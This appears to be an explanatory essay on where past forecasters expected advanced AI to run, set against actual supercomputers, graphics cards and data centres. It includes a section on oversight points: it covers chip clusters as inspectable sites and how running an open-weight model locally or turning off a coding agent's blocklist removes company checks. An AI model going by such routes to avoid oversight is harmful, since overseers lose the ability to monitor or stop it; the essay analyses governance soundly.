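# Where advanced AI was expected to run: forecasts from the 1990s to the 2010s and what followed

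## What it means to say where an AI runs

Between the 1990s and the 2010s, people who forecast when advanced artificial intelligence would arrive often also named the kind of machine it would run on. Some expected a government supercomputer. Others wrote about volunteers' computers joined over the internet, a cheap machine at home or inside a robot, or rented computers in somebody else's building. Most of these forecasters wanted to know when such AI would come, and they discussed the machine because its speed or price determined their estimate. Capable AI systems now exist, so readers can compare the machines in those forecasts with the machines in use. The comparison needs some care because "where an AI runs" has more than one meaning.

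### Three places for one system

A current AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer runs the network on a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Those chips must exchange data constantly. Inference is the computation the finished model later performs to turn an input into an answer or an action.

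Training a model takes far more computation than running it once, which is called inference. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report on brain computation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 arithmetic operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. But a popular model handles so many requests that inference can take more computation in total than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's estimate that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it spent on machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The paper estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

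Weights are numbers, so they can be copied like any other file. A company can train a model in one building and run it in twenty others. If the company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without asking permission, though that may take far more than a home computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) already expected AI to be trained in one place and run in many. Big computers "at the factory" would do the training, perhaps with a thousand times the power that fits in a robot, and the manufacturer would then copy the results into a great many robots with modest processors.

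Coding agents add a third location, the place where the AI's actions take effect. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions with little supervision. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and repairs software. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the program runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with the model over the network. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the program sends the request and some of the code to the model, the model computes a correction in a data centre, and the program changes the file on the user's computer. The model's weights stay in the data centre, and its training, which happened earlier, may well have taken place in another building.

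Companies and customers can change each of these places without changing the others. In the web version of Claude Code, the program runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and works on a copy of the user's files, so its actions also take place off the laptop. A customer can also buy access to the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but the model does not necessarily run on the seller's infrastructure. Microsoft's service, for example, forwards requests to Anthropic's infrastructure. For a related product, Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* lists a setting that keeps inference in the United States and, separately, an option to run the program on a server next to the customer's own data.

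A household robot whose model runs in a distant data centre would confirm an old forecast that AI would act in the home, but contradict one that inference would happen there. An author who wrote only that there would be "AI in the home" may have meant either.

### Four machines and the units for comparing them

In the older forecasts, a supercomputer is one very large machine with fast internal links, usually owned by a state. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), mentions one that the US government had ordered for $94 million for work on its nuclear weapons. Volunteer computing, which Bostrom called metacomputing, joins many privately owned computers over the internet for a single task. A personal machine is a computer, phone or robot that one user owns and that runs the model itself. A laptop with Claude Code on it does not count, because the model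 runs elsewhere. A cloud data centre is a building of servers that its owner or paying customers use remotely.

These categories overlap. Sastry and colleagues use "AI supercomputers" to mean tens of thousands of chips on high-speed links, and these machines are housed in large data centres, many of them owned by companies that rent out computing. Someone who predicted in 1997 that AI would run on a supercomputer was therefore right about how the machine is built, but wrong about who owns it if they assumed a government would. Forecasts are easier to assess by looking separately at who owns the machine, how its processors connect, and whether other people use it too.

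Speed is the other thing the forecasts compare. The authors of the 1990s counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. Later authors mostly count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Moravec's figure for matching the human brain was 100 million MIPS, which converts as follows:

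100 million MIPS = 10^8 × 10^6 instructions per second = 10^14 instructions per second

Bostrom cites the same estimate as 10^14 "ops". Reading this as 10^14 FLOP/s is reasonable for a rough comparison but wrong in detail, because many instructions do no arithmetic and a modern chip can perform many arithmetic operations with a single instruction.

A computer can have very different speed ratings for different tasks, and each can be correct. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec multiplied the two figures and rated the machine at about 3 million MIPS. Its general-purpose speed was about 1,000 MIPS, 3,000 times lower, because its special chips could process only chess moves.

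A machine's speed is also different from the amount of computation a task requires. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A machine fast enough to run an AI may therefore be far too slow to train it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. If one instruction counts as one operation, a computer running at Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to perform that many.

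Neither unit measures how fast data moves. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link or memory can move per second, and a processor waiting for data does no useful work. For this reason, Open Philanthropy's report cautions against using a FLOP/s estimate to infer which actual computer could match a person. It cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the simulated connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Bandwidth also distinguishes a supercomputer from a volunteer network with the same total FLOP/s, because data moves far faster between processors in one hall than between homes.

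### What location has to do with oversight

An oversight point is a place in the making or running of an AI where an outsider can see, measure or stop something. The outsider might be a government inspector or the company whose servers a customer is using. Sastry and colleagues treat every stage of a model's life, from design to deployment, as a possible point of intervention. They single out computing hardware because it is physical. Chips take up space, draw power and serve one user at a time, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and weights at almost no cost.

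Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The same authors calculate that one cluster Amazon announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A building for such a machine needs permits and an allocation of electricity, and most large data centres show up on satellite images. The authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary from a research centre in this field, says that nobody can "inconspicuously" acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips that advanced training takes. Inspectors could visit 140 buildings but not millions of homes, and nobody could tell from the street whether a home computer was running a model or a game.

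The argument has gaps, several of which Sastry and colleagues point out themselves. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although the researchers knew of no hidden AI supercomputer. Finding the building does not reveal which model is inside. To establish that, the owner would have to monitor customers' work and report on it, which raises a privacy problem, and most data centres do plenty of computing unrelated to AI. Once a developer has released a model's weights, many individuals can run it themselves, leaving no central site to inspect. Some narrow models may be dangerous yet need little computing.

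Training itself can also be spread over many sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advances in distributed computing have already made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities. This weakens the case for monitoring buildings only somewhat, because the claim covers many projects rather than all of them, and the report's figures for pre-training are still in the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A regulator concerned mainly with the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, still has large buildings to monitor.

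Expectations about where AI would run influenced expectations about how it could be controlled, because oversight depends partly on location. The coding agent, for example, can be overseen at different points depending on how its user sets it up. Prompts and answers pass through the servers of whichever company runs the model, so that company can refuse a request or cut off an account. In the web version, all outbound traffic also goes through a proxy, which Anthropic uses for audit logs and to prevent abuse. On a laptop the check is weaker. Before the agent's web tool opens a page, the program compares the site's name with a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, but the user can turn this off in the settings. If the user replaces Anthropic's model with an open-weight one that runs on the laptop, prompts and answers no longer pass through any company's servers, so no company can block them.

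### Scoring a forecast of place

Scoring one of these forecasts fairly means recording what the author wrote, how firmly the author stated it, which assumptions led to it, and which of those assumptions held.

This report starts with the wording of the forecasts because later readers tend to make it more definite than it was. Bostrom, for example, defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly leaves open whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He describes a volunteer computing project and suggests that brain simulations might suit such a network, but he sets that possibility aside in his calculation and measures progress by the fastest supercomputer. He did not predict that superintelligence would run on a volunteer network or on a supercomputer.

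Bostrom's confidence is just as easy to misreport. In the abstract, he outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also outline a case against, and that he gave the event less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The original wording was therefore hedged, but he gave no probability until the postscript, and few readers in 1998 could have guessed it.

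A forecast's assumptions need to be assessed separately because each can fail on its own. Moravec wrote that the 100 million MIPS would arrive in home computers before 2030, which is a forecast about consumer hardware. The claim that the most capable AI will run in people's homes also assumes that this much computing is enough, that somebody has written or trained the software, and that nobody gets better results from a much bigger machine. Moravec did argue for parts of this, partly on grounds of cost. But home computers could reach his speed on time while the most capable AI stayed in data centres, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" could not record both results. A forecast can also get the location right for a reason that turned out to be false, and it then deserves less credit than one that was right for the correct reason.

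Most of these forecasters were predicting when AI would arrive, and their choice of yardstick often implied where it would run, without any argument about where it should. Open Philanthropy's report treats Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as classic forecasters of AI's arrival. Moravec's main graph shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards, so the machine at the end of the curve is necessarily a personal computer. Bostrom's yardstick was the fastest computer in existence, though by 2000 he preferred to measure how much computing $100 million would buy. Even with the same estimate of the brain's computing power, a curve for supercomputers and a curve for cheap machines give different dates and imply different owners.

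The forecasts that people still read are also a selected sample of what was written about AI between 1990 and 2019. They survive because their authors became well known, because others reprinted them, or because they were strikingly right or wrong. The duller predictions in conference papers and trade magazines are mostly forgotten. The success rate of the famous forecasts therefore can't be taken as the rate for forecasters in general. Readers can still identify which step in an individual forecast's reasoning was wrong, provided the author wrote the steps down.

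## Estimating the machine from the human brain

Forecasters in the 1990s could not measure how much computing a humanlike AI would need, because nobody had built one. Most of them based their estimates on the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then extended the historical growth of computer speed to predict when computers would reach that speed.

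### Moravec's retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it well, and robotics researchers had already written vision software that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes roughly ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives:

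1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and arrived at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. This step assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

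Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate applies only to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as Kasparov. That fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which Moravec called plausible. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check adds little support. An efficiency of one part in 3,000 would imply a brain a hundred times more powerful than Moravec estimated.

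Moravec based his growth curve on the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, because he thought nobody would dedicate a supercomputer to imitating one person. That speed had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. This would take until about 2016 at the 12-month rate, 2024 at the 18-month rate and 2033 at the two-year rate. His published forecast was the 2020s, so he did not simply extend the fastest recent growth.

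### Bostrom's synapses

Bostrom counted signals instead. Neurons pass signals to each other through junctions called synapses, and he multiplied rough averages for the whole brain:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He considered this close to an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise, and a program might not need to copy that redundancy. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound.

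His growth curve started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The number of doublings still needed is:

doublings = log2(target speed ÷ 1.5 × 10^12)

Reaching 10^14 takes 6.1 doublings, which would end in early 2004 at 12 months each or early 2007 at 18 months each. Bostrom gave a slightly wider range, "between 2004 and 2008". For the upper bound he gave 2015 or 2024, dates that follow from the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which needs 17.3 doublings. The rounded 10^17 would give 2014 and 2022. All these dates are for the world's best supercomputer, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had machines that fast.

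The two brain estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, but under exponential growth they move the date by only 10 to 17 years. A tenfold error in the brain figure adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or between three and five years. Bostrom noted that a finer time resolution would raise his estimate tenfold without delaying the machine much. Errors in the growth rate matter more. Over 17 doublings, a doubling time of 18 months rather than 12 adds almost nine years. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and his upper dates fell after that.

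He repeated the exercise in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), using the same range for the brain but a slower doubling time of two years, and concluded that supercomputers would reach the upper figure before 2019. The arithmetic works only if it starts from Blue Gene, a computer with a speed of 10^15 that IBM was planning for about 2005. At that doubling time, a further hundredfold increase takes 13 years.

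### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil's figure for the brain lies between those two bounds. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimated that matching the function of all the brain's regions would take 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second. Using the semiconductor industry's projections, he expected $1,000 to buy that speed "by around 2020". His figure was a hundred times Moravec's, and his date was up to ten years earlier. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary of his book of that name, quotes him calling the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and reports that he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

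By the end of the 2000s, some forecasters no longer saw matching the brain's estimated computing power as the obstacle to human-level AI. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, plotted the speeds of the fastest computers over 50 years. He extended the trend to about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. His most likely date for roughly human-level AI was 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

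### The supercomputers came roughly on time

Scoring these forecasts requires choosing a precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. A chip can process many more short numbers than long ones in the same time, so its speed rating depends heavily on the precision. Physical simulations often need 64 bits, while neural networks usually work well with far fewer.

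TOP500, which has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993, measures their speed with Linpack, a 64-bit test in which the machine solves a very large set of equations. Its *ASCI Red* page lists a measured speed of 1.34 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10^12 for the leading machine of November 1997. Bostrom's starting figure lies between the two. Supercomputers reached the later thresholds as follows.

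| Forecast | Speed (FLOP/s) | Forecast date | First top-ranked machine above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | BlueGene/L, June 2005 |
| Bostrom in 2000, upper figure | 10^17 | before 2019 | Summit, June 2018 |
| Bostrom, unrounded upper bound | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2015 or 2024 | Fugaku, June 2020 |
| Legg | 10^18 | about 2020 | Frontier, June 2022 |
| Legg | 10^20 | before 2030 | none by November 2026 |

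Supercomputers reached both ends of Bostrom's range within the dates he gave. BlueGene/L achieved 1.37 × 10^14 floating-point operations per second on TOP500's *June 2005* list. Summit followed with 1.22 × 10^17 on the *June 2018* list, and ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) confirms that no earlier system had passed 10^17. Fugaku entered at 4.16 × 10^17, according to TOP500 (2020).

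His forecast from 2000 was right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. In October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached only about a quarter of the speed he had counted on. Supercomputer speeds then doubled about every 17 months until Summit arrived, instead of every two years, as he had assumed.

Legg narrowly missed his 2020 figure. Fugaku stood at 4.42 × 10^17 on TOP500's *November 2020* list, a little under half of what he had forecast, and the first machine above 10^18 appeared on the *June 2022* list. From ASCI Red to Frontier, the record doubled every 15 months on average, between Bostrom's two rates. ASCI Red had 9,152 single-core processors, while Fugaku had about 159,000 with 48 cores each. Roughly four of the 18 doublings between them came from buying more processors, and a household with $1,000 to spend can't speed up its computer that way.

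The record speed has grown more slowly since 2022. LineShine, a Chinese machine, leads the November 2026 list with a speed of 2.2 × 10^18, so the record took four years to double. To reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, it would have to double about every seven months. But the list is no longer a good guide to the largest machines. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new, the fewest in its history (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI computing installed worldwide equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a Chinese news report (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026).

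One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of about 10^20. Companies already train AI on clusters of that size, which reach Legg's figure for 2030 when measured at 16 bits. But Legg plotted speeds on a 64-bit test, and the highest speed on that test is still 45 times lower than his figure.

Precision also changes how individual machines rank. El Capitan, the American machine that ranks second to LineShine on the standard test, reaches 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on that test and 1.67 × 10^19 on one that allows lower-precision numbers, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine, which has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, reaches only 7.9 × 10^18 on the second test and drops to fourth place.

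### The thousand-dollar machine

Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting what a consumer could buy, and the nearest match is a graphics card, a processor designed to draw images for computer games. Nvidia's RTX 5080 went on sale on 30 January 2025 for $999, as The FPS Review reported. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* page lists 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 billion cycles per second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in one cycle, so the card can do up to 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The table uses the ratings in hmc-tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs*.

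| Precision | Operations per second | Against Moravec's 10^14 | Against Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 8.8 × 10^11 | 114 times too slow | 11,000 times too slow |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 1.8 times too slow | 178 times too slow |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10^14 | reached | 44 to 89 times too slow |
| 4-bit, matrix circuits, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | exceeded 18 times | 5.6 times too slow |

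The 16-bit and 32-bit rows are the fairest comparison for AI work, and on those Moravec's forecast was roughly met by early 2025, in the middle of the decade he named. The match is loose, partly because his MIPS ratings came from benchmarks that tested the whole machine, including memory, while the card's ratings are theoretical peaks. The card also needs a computer around it, which costs extra, but US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so $1,000 in Moravec's money would have covered more than the card.

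The graphics card that reached Moravec's number is also more specialised than the machine he described. In the peer commentary on his article, a systems architect named Dan Clemmensen questioned the assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware might be fleeting, though he accepted graphics hardware as a strong example of it.

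Graphics cards have since become more expensive for consumers. In October, Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reported that the card cost twice its launch price, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had risen 35 per cent in three months. A thousand dollars therefore buys about half as much of the RTX 5080's speed as it did in early 2025, whereas Moravec's curve had no period in which computing became more expensive.

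Five years after Kurzweil's date, the RTX 5080 was still 178 times too slow at 32 bits, and even its highest rating fell short. At one doubling every two years, a 178-fold gap takes 15 years to close, and actual growth may have been slower. In 2009 Legg had seen a PC with two high-end graphics cards reach about 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits, or 5 × 10^12 per card. The RTX 5080 is about 11 times faster, which means speed doubled roughly every four years. The comparison is rough because Legg didn't give the price of those cards, but chip designers clearly got much of their later improvement from shorter numbers and special matrix circuits.

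The forecasts were much further off on memory than on speed. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and argued that computers tend to have about one megabyte for every MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, less than one six-thousandth of his figure. Bostrom left memory out of his dates because he thought it would be no harder to provide than speed. The ratio that both men relied on did not hold for graphics cards. Moravec himself had written that a machine with little memory for its speed seems fast but can run only small programs. A buyer in 2025 could get the arithmetic speed Moravec called for, but not enough memory for a program that stores as many values as a brain has synapses.

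### How far the retina can mislead

The accuracy of the hardware forecast doesn't settle whether 10^14 was the right target. Anders Sandberg, a researcher with an interest in neural simulation, raised this question within months of the article, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina is highly optimised and unusually regular, and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more in the same space. He considered any estimate of the whole brain from the retina "very uncertain".

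Sandberg then tried two other calculations. Comparing neurons instead of volume, he found the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this was a slip, since a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. His other calculation did raise it. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns, each a cluster of around 100 neurons acting as a unit, and assumed that each column connects to 1 per cent of the others:

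10^8 columns × 10^6 connections × 100 signals per second = 10^16 signals per second

At one instruction per signal, this is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate and the same as Kurzweil's later figure. The highest estimate from Sandberg's two approaches is 10,000 times the lowest.

Moravec defended volume as the better measure. He replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so the brain should get the most computing out of each unit of tissue rather than out of each cell. He admitted that his figure, which was based on the retina, might be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue. It might also be too low, because evolution may have found better designs for tissue that doesn't have to be transparent. He rejected counting signals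 altogether because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

That is a fair objection to both Sandberg's second calculation and Bostrom's upper bound, because a program may get the same result without copying every signal. It doesn't fix the problem with the retina figure, which extrapolates from one unusual tissue to the whole brain. A more detailed simulation would also need far more computing. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 realistic neurons, and estimated that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. LineShine can do about a ninth of that at 64-bit precision.

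When BlueGene/L exceeded the lower estimate of 10^14 in 2005, Bostrom noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The estimate may have been too low. The lack of a breakthrough does not show that it was, however, because Bostrom had also listed software as a separate requirement and expected AI researchers to wait years for such a machine.

### A speed for running, but no total for training

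All of these estimates give the computing speed needed to run one mind at about the pace of a person. Estimating the total computation for training from the brain's speed also requires an assumption about how long the learning lasts.

A person takes about 20 years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, to grow up. A machine running for that long would perform 6 × 10^22 operations at Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, or 1.6 × 10^26 at Bostrom's unrounded upper bound. Bostrom imagined machines learning "in the same way a child does", through contact with human adults. A machine that learned this way could use the same hardware for learning and thinking, so the developer would need time more than extra hardware.

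Companies don't wait 20 years for a computation to finish, so they need much faster machines. To perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, in 100 days, a machine must sustain about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. That is more than 100,000 times the speed of Moravec's home computer. The threshold is a legal one and doesn't measure what humanlike AI requires, but the gap is so large that a modest change to the threshold wouldn't change the kind of building needed.

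Moravec came closest to seeing this. He expected factory computers to train his robots' software, with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, or 10^17 instructions per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 32 years. He was right that large computers would train the software and a smaller one would run it, but finishing the training in 100 days would take a factory computer about a hundred times more powerful than he predicted. He also based his forecast of dates only on when the robot's own cheap computer would be fast enough, and left out the factory computers.

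Bostrom also noticed how much computing training required, but he considered this a flaw in the algorithm. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and that training time rose steeply with size. He expected neuroscience to reveal better learning rules by about 2012. Developers instead kept backpropagation and used much more computing.

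In the same 1998 commentary, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Moravec's model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each one. Moravec had sketched a model in which humanlike AI arrives once a researcher's ordinary computer reaches 100 million MIPS, provided that enough researchers have done enough trial and error by then. He wrote that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", and that engineers had already repeated much of that work. He expected a growing robot industry to do the rest, through the efforts of hundreds of thousands of people. In modern training, computers carry out most of the trial and error, so the expense is for computation rather than the industry payroll Moravec expected.

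Legg, writing 11 years later, had better evidence. He mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained large neural networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors, and he noted that more computing power would help researchers search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. But he still measured hardware by its speed and gave no figure for how many operations the search or the training would take.

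## Who would pay for a very large machine

On the estimates in the last section, supercomputers would match the brain many years before cheap computers did. But Moravec expected nobody to use one for AI. The biggest machines of 1998 cost about $20 million, and their successors ten years later would be more than fast enough to imitate a mind. A physicist could use such a machine for calculations that nothing else could do, while an AI running on it would replace one person, and there was no shortage of people. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, for instance when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

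His date depends largely on this assumption. A fall in price from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 halvings. At one halving a year, a machine that cost $20 million in 2008 would cost $1,000 in about 2022, within the decade he named. If someone had been willing to pay the full price, the same reasoning would have put the hardware for humanlike AI in 2008.

Bostrom made a milder version of the assumption. He allowed at most ten years for AI researchers to catch up with the best supercomputers, and he thought the delay would be shorter if funding agencies recognized what AI might do. He also doubted that money could speed things up much in the short term. The $94 million machine for American nuclear weapons work was only twice as fast as the best computer already running.

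History supported both men's views. Bostrom quotes Moravec's account, in which AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The price of computing fell about as fast as budgets did, so AI programs ran at roughly 1 MIPS for decades. Most supercomputers belonged to weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency's codebreakers, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines.

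Moravec had also tried a large machine and been unimpressed. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a company that built computers out of thousands of small processors. He tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on 4,096 of them, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. That was only twice the speed of the workstation on his desk, which ran at 20 MIPS.

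### Ten researchers with a supercomputer each

If computing power sets the pace of AI, giving all the computers to a few researchers could speed up progress. In March 1998 Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse buying supercomputers for a handful of researchers and firing the rest. Moravec answered that moving all the equipment to 1 per cent of AI sites would give each of those sites 100 times the power, a lead of about seven years. He added that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work. The selected researchers would still have ten times their old computing power, which is worth more than three years at one doubling a year.

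Moravec then worked out his model of AI's arrival in numbers. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The workstation must become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each succeed in about year 20. Concentrating the same $100 million of hardware money on fewer people saves one year for every doubling of each person's share:

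year of full AI = 20 − log2(computing per researcher ÷ $100,000)

| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Year of full AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

The formula gives 13.4 for the last row, which Moravec rounded up. He also did not count the dismissed researchers' salaries as money for hardware. Adding them would bring the dates forward by at most another year.

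He rejected the last row mainly because he thought ten people could not make enough discoveries. In his view, engineers were repeating evolution's work about ten million times faster than nature had, but only because so many of them contributed. Many contributions depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." He also argued that rare machines have poor software and break down more often. Even if the ten succeeded, the public might wait several more years for AI, since few applications would justify spending $10 million a year on one. In his model that price falls to $100,000 in about year 20, so concentrating the money would produce the first AI sooner but would not make AI affordable any sooner.

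Hanson replied that calculating the best plan would require what economists call a production function, a rule giving the number of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computers. For example, if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best policy would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

If 1998 is year 1, year 14 is 2011, which is coincidentally a year before the neural network results that started the current period of AI. In Moravec's model, year 14 is when ten people with $10 million of computing each build an AI with full human performance. The best-known program of 2012 sorted photographs into categories, and its creators trained it on two graphics cards. Moravec's model was also an illustration with round numbers, and he presented its last row as a case he did not believe in.

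In April a reader named David Villa challenged the premise about money. He thought it was worth $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that $30 or $40 million might buy something cleverer than a human, which could then design its own cheaper successors. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people found the idea plausible. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which was considered an oddity and had little support until governments took an interest in the bomb. He preferred to work patiently towards AI "around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years, because computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money.

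He did expect large sums eventually. He wrote that if companies began selling useful household and factory robots in the following decade, market forces would produce "investment dwarfing any government program." He also wondered whether Microsoft or another company might give its researchers far more computing power.

### Governments that did pay

Governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines for AI. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for processing knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) describes the original goal as a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands.

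The prototype was to have 1,000 processors and perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, according to an official overview that Kahaner (1993) relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. An inference is one step of deduction from a stored rule. The designers expected intelligence to come from chains of these steps, so they built hardware specially for programs written as logical rules. The ministry spent about 8 billion yen on basic technology, 22 billion on subsystems and 25 billion on the final machines. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, for a project with around 100 young engineers.

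The engineers reached at least the lower end of their speed target. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* reports that the largest machine had 512 processors. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, credits the machines with about 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), though he concedes that these "may not quite be the original LIPS", meaning that the unit had changed. But the computer did not talk, and by 1989 the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the AI advances they first expected.

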